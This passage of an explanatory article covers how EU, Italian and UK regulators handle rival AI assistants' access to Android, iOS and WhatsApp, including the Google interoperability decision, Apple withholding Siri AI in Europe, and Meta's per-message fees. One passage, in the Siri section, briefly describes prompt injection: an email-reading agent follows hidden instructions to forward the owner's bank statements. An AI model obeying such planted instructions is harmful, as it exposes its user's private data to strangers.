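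One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". No agent is completely safe from attack, so a strict examiner could fail any of them, and a regulator would struggle to show that the examiner had been too strict. Wolters Kluwer notes that the final decision drops several requirements to provide particular APIs and instead requires only an equivalent result. Anyone can test whether an API works, but it takes much longer to establish whether two assistants get equally good results. Outsiders will also have less information because the Commission will now publish fewer of Google's progress reports.

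The analysis contrasts this with the Commission's earlier decision on Apple, which covered headphones, watches and similar devices, and under which a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from interoperability. The most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission considers an agent that can read messages and spend money more dangerous than headphones, which seems reasonable.

The decision carries no fine because it tells Google how to comply and doesn't find that it has broken the law. It is still binding, and Google can challenge it in court, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). A second decision, issued the same day, requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web, from January 2027 at a price set by a formula. This would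 reduce Google's advantage in knowing what people search for and click on, but Google would keep its knowledge of individual users.

The Commission is also investigating whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers. Even if they do, a large insurer would still find it easier to buy from a cloud company it had already approved.

### Why iPhones in the EU have no Siri AI

On the day Apple introduced Siri AI, it announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says the company would have had to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases and act in every app as soon as Siri AI launched. It also warns that attackers can hijack AI systems, which is a real danger. An agent that reads email may follow instructions hidden in a stranger's message, such as to forward the owner's bank statements.

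Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could use Siri AI's features more safely. It offered to introduce this gradually over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale, but the Commission rejected the offer.

Euronews (2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as calling the decision "Apple's and Apple's only". He said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching products, and that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards and had asked for an exemption instead. Il Sole 24 Ore likewise describes the 18 months as an exemption that Brussels refused.

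Both sides therefore agree on most of the facts, but Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and give competitors equal access later, while the Commission wanted both at once. Eighteen months is a long time in this market, and Muse, dots and Duet did not exist 18 months ago. By the time competitors got equal access, many iPhone owners would have had a year or more to get used to Siri AI. But the Commission has been patient with Google. Gemini began operating other companies' apps on a few phones in early 2026, and rivals may have to wait until August 2027 to do the same. The difference is that Gemini was already on the market when the Commission acted, while Apple asked for the delay in advance.

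Apple's security argument would be stronger if it had kept Siri AI off the Mac as well. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* notes that macOS is fairly unrestricted, and that outside software can already do much of what Apple warns about there. Apple could answer that people carry their phones everywhere and keep more of their lives on them, but an iPhone owner with a Mac often has the same messages on both.

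The Android decision came five weeks after Apple's announcement and may suggest a way to resolve the dispute. If Google is allowed to require a certificate before a rival reads data from other apps, Apple can reasonably ask for something similar. Apple would still have to open the features to certified assistants on time, and the talks had failed over that requirement.

Tim Cook, then still speaking for Apple, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, held a video call on June 30, but it ended without a launch of Siri AI in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). In mid-October Apple was still "working constructively with the EU" and gave no date, according to a later item listed with MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026). By then the absence of Siri AI had begun to affect hardware. Apple is not selling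 HomeView, its new $299 smart home hub, in the EU, because the device depends on Siri AI.

So far the rule has left Siri AI unavailable on European iPhones, so it has no advantage there. ChatGPT has one fewer competitor as a result, but it still cannot read users' text messages. The older Siri has a button and a wake word, and Article 6(7) covers features that Apple already uses. However, the Commission's detailed decisions on Apple deal with nine connectivity features, mostly for connected devices, and with how developers request access to other features. A lab that wanted to use the side button would have to request access and might have to argue its case for a long time.

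### WhatsApp and the rival chatbots

The dispute over WhatsApp moved faster, because regulators used ordinary competition law and its power to issue emergency orders.

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the service that lets businesses send and receive WhatsApp messages. From January 15, 2026, no company could use the service to offer a general-purpose chatbot, though Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained on WhatsApp. An airline could still use AI to answer passengers, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT, which it said more than 50 million people had used on WhatsApp. Meta said that chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes, and that people could reach the chatbots through app stores and websites.

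Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had put Meta AI into WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the case continued. An authority can issue such an *interim measure* if it finds a likely abuse and thinks the harm could become irreparable before its final decision. The European Commission opened its own case for the rest of the European Economic Area the same month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to issue a similar order.

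Meta partly gave way in March, saying it would let rival chatbots back on WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months for a fee of roughly 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the country. A user who gets ten answers a day would cost the chatbot's maker about €15 to €40 a month. A ChatGPT subscription costs around €23 a month, and most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Offering a free chatbot on WhatsApp makes little sense at those prices, which Meta AI and now Muse don't have to pay.

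The case shows that the price of access matters as well as the right to it. An order that restored free access would end Meta's power to keep rivals out of people's chats, but Meta could still place a Meta AI button above the conversations on WhatsApp's own screen. Few Americans have ever used Meta AI, so that button is worth less than one might expect from its position. Access is worth far more to a start-up that operates through messaging apps, such as Instinct, than to OpenAI, which has a very popular app of its own.

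### The UK's lighter approach

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" for their mobile platforms in October 2025. The status is a little like being a gatekeeper, except that the CMA writes requirements for each company as it sees a need, rather than applying a fixed list of duties. The CMA concluded that AI was unlikely to weaken the two companies' hold on phones within the five years the status lasts.

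In February 2026 the CMA accepted commitments from both companies instead of imposing rules. The most relevant to assistants is Apple's promise to consider requests for access to iOS and iPadOS features fairly and objectively. OpenAI could use this to ask for the side button or for permission to read messages. Apple could not ignore the request, but it could still refuse if it gave a proper reason, so Siri would keep most of its privileges. The CMA has said it could impose binding requirements if the commitments do not work.

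iPhone owners in Britain got Siri AI at launch, but those in the EU did not. Apple evidently finds the British approach easier to accept, which suggests that Britain requires little of the company.

### "New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers"

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants to go further. Colville presented its report *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers* in November 2026. The institute fears that people will come to do nearly everything through one agent, and that the only companies able to offer one will be the few that already own the phones, browsers and shops. An agent's owner could then charge merchants high commissions, send buyers to whichever seller paid most, or use what it knows about each person to set the price they see.

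An earlier newsletter from the Open Markets Institute suggests a rule like the one the United States and Europe used to open their telephone markets, which made the old monopolies connect new competitors on equal terms. Amazon could likewise be required to admit every agent on the same terms, not only its partners' agents. A neutral body would set security standards, so that a company like Amazon could not use safety as an excuse to exclude an agent such as Perplexity's Comet. The same rules would apply to the makers of the new agents.

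Requiring equal access to shops would stop Amazon from reserving its customers for Alexa, which neither the Google judgment nor the Android decision does. Amazon would keep its warehouses, prices and range, which bring most people there. The telephone comparison is imperfect because a call is much the same whichever company connects it, and one network could hardly harm another's customers by placing one. An agent can order the wrong pushchair or leak a password, so the terms of access need to cover more than price.

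The oddest feature of the Android decision is that Google helps decide which of its competitors are safe. A neutral examiner would at least avoid this, but it would need funding and staff who understand attacks that change every month. Before the final decision, Google said the EU's measures could "compromise user privacy, security, and innovation", as quoted in The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android*.

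Others doubt that regulators can do this work well. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) argues that officials without technical training should not design complicated systems, and remarks that giving rivals free access still costs Google something. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns that the DMA may date quickly because lawmakers did not write it with AI in mind. The act's rules on choice screens show some sign of this. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI* explains that a gatekeeper has to show a choice screen for agents only if the Commission has designated its agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine. That gap may not matter much, since choice screens have led few people to switch search engines.

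The objection that mandatory sharing discourages investment is harder to dismiss. Suppose a new Android feature would cost Google $200 million to build, and would bring in $150 million by making Android phones more attractive and another $100 million by putting Gemini ahead of ChatGPT. If Google can keep the feature for Gemini, it builds it and earns $50 million. If Google has to share the feature from the first day, it would not get the extra $100 million and would lose $50 million overall, so it does not build it. Everyone with an Android phone is then worse off, including ChatGPT users.

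But if more attractive phones brought in $250 million, Google would build the feature under either rule. The access rule would also give OpenAI and small companies a reason to invest in things that are worthless to them without access. Siri AI is the clearest case of the first kind of loss, but Apple had already built it and held it back only in the EU, which is a smaller loss than never building it. Gemini may be a better test after August 2027, when Google must give rivals each new function of the 11 features as soon as Gemini gets it. If Google then starts releasing its best features everywhere except Europe, the critics will have a good argument.
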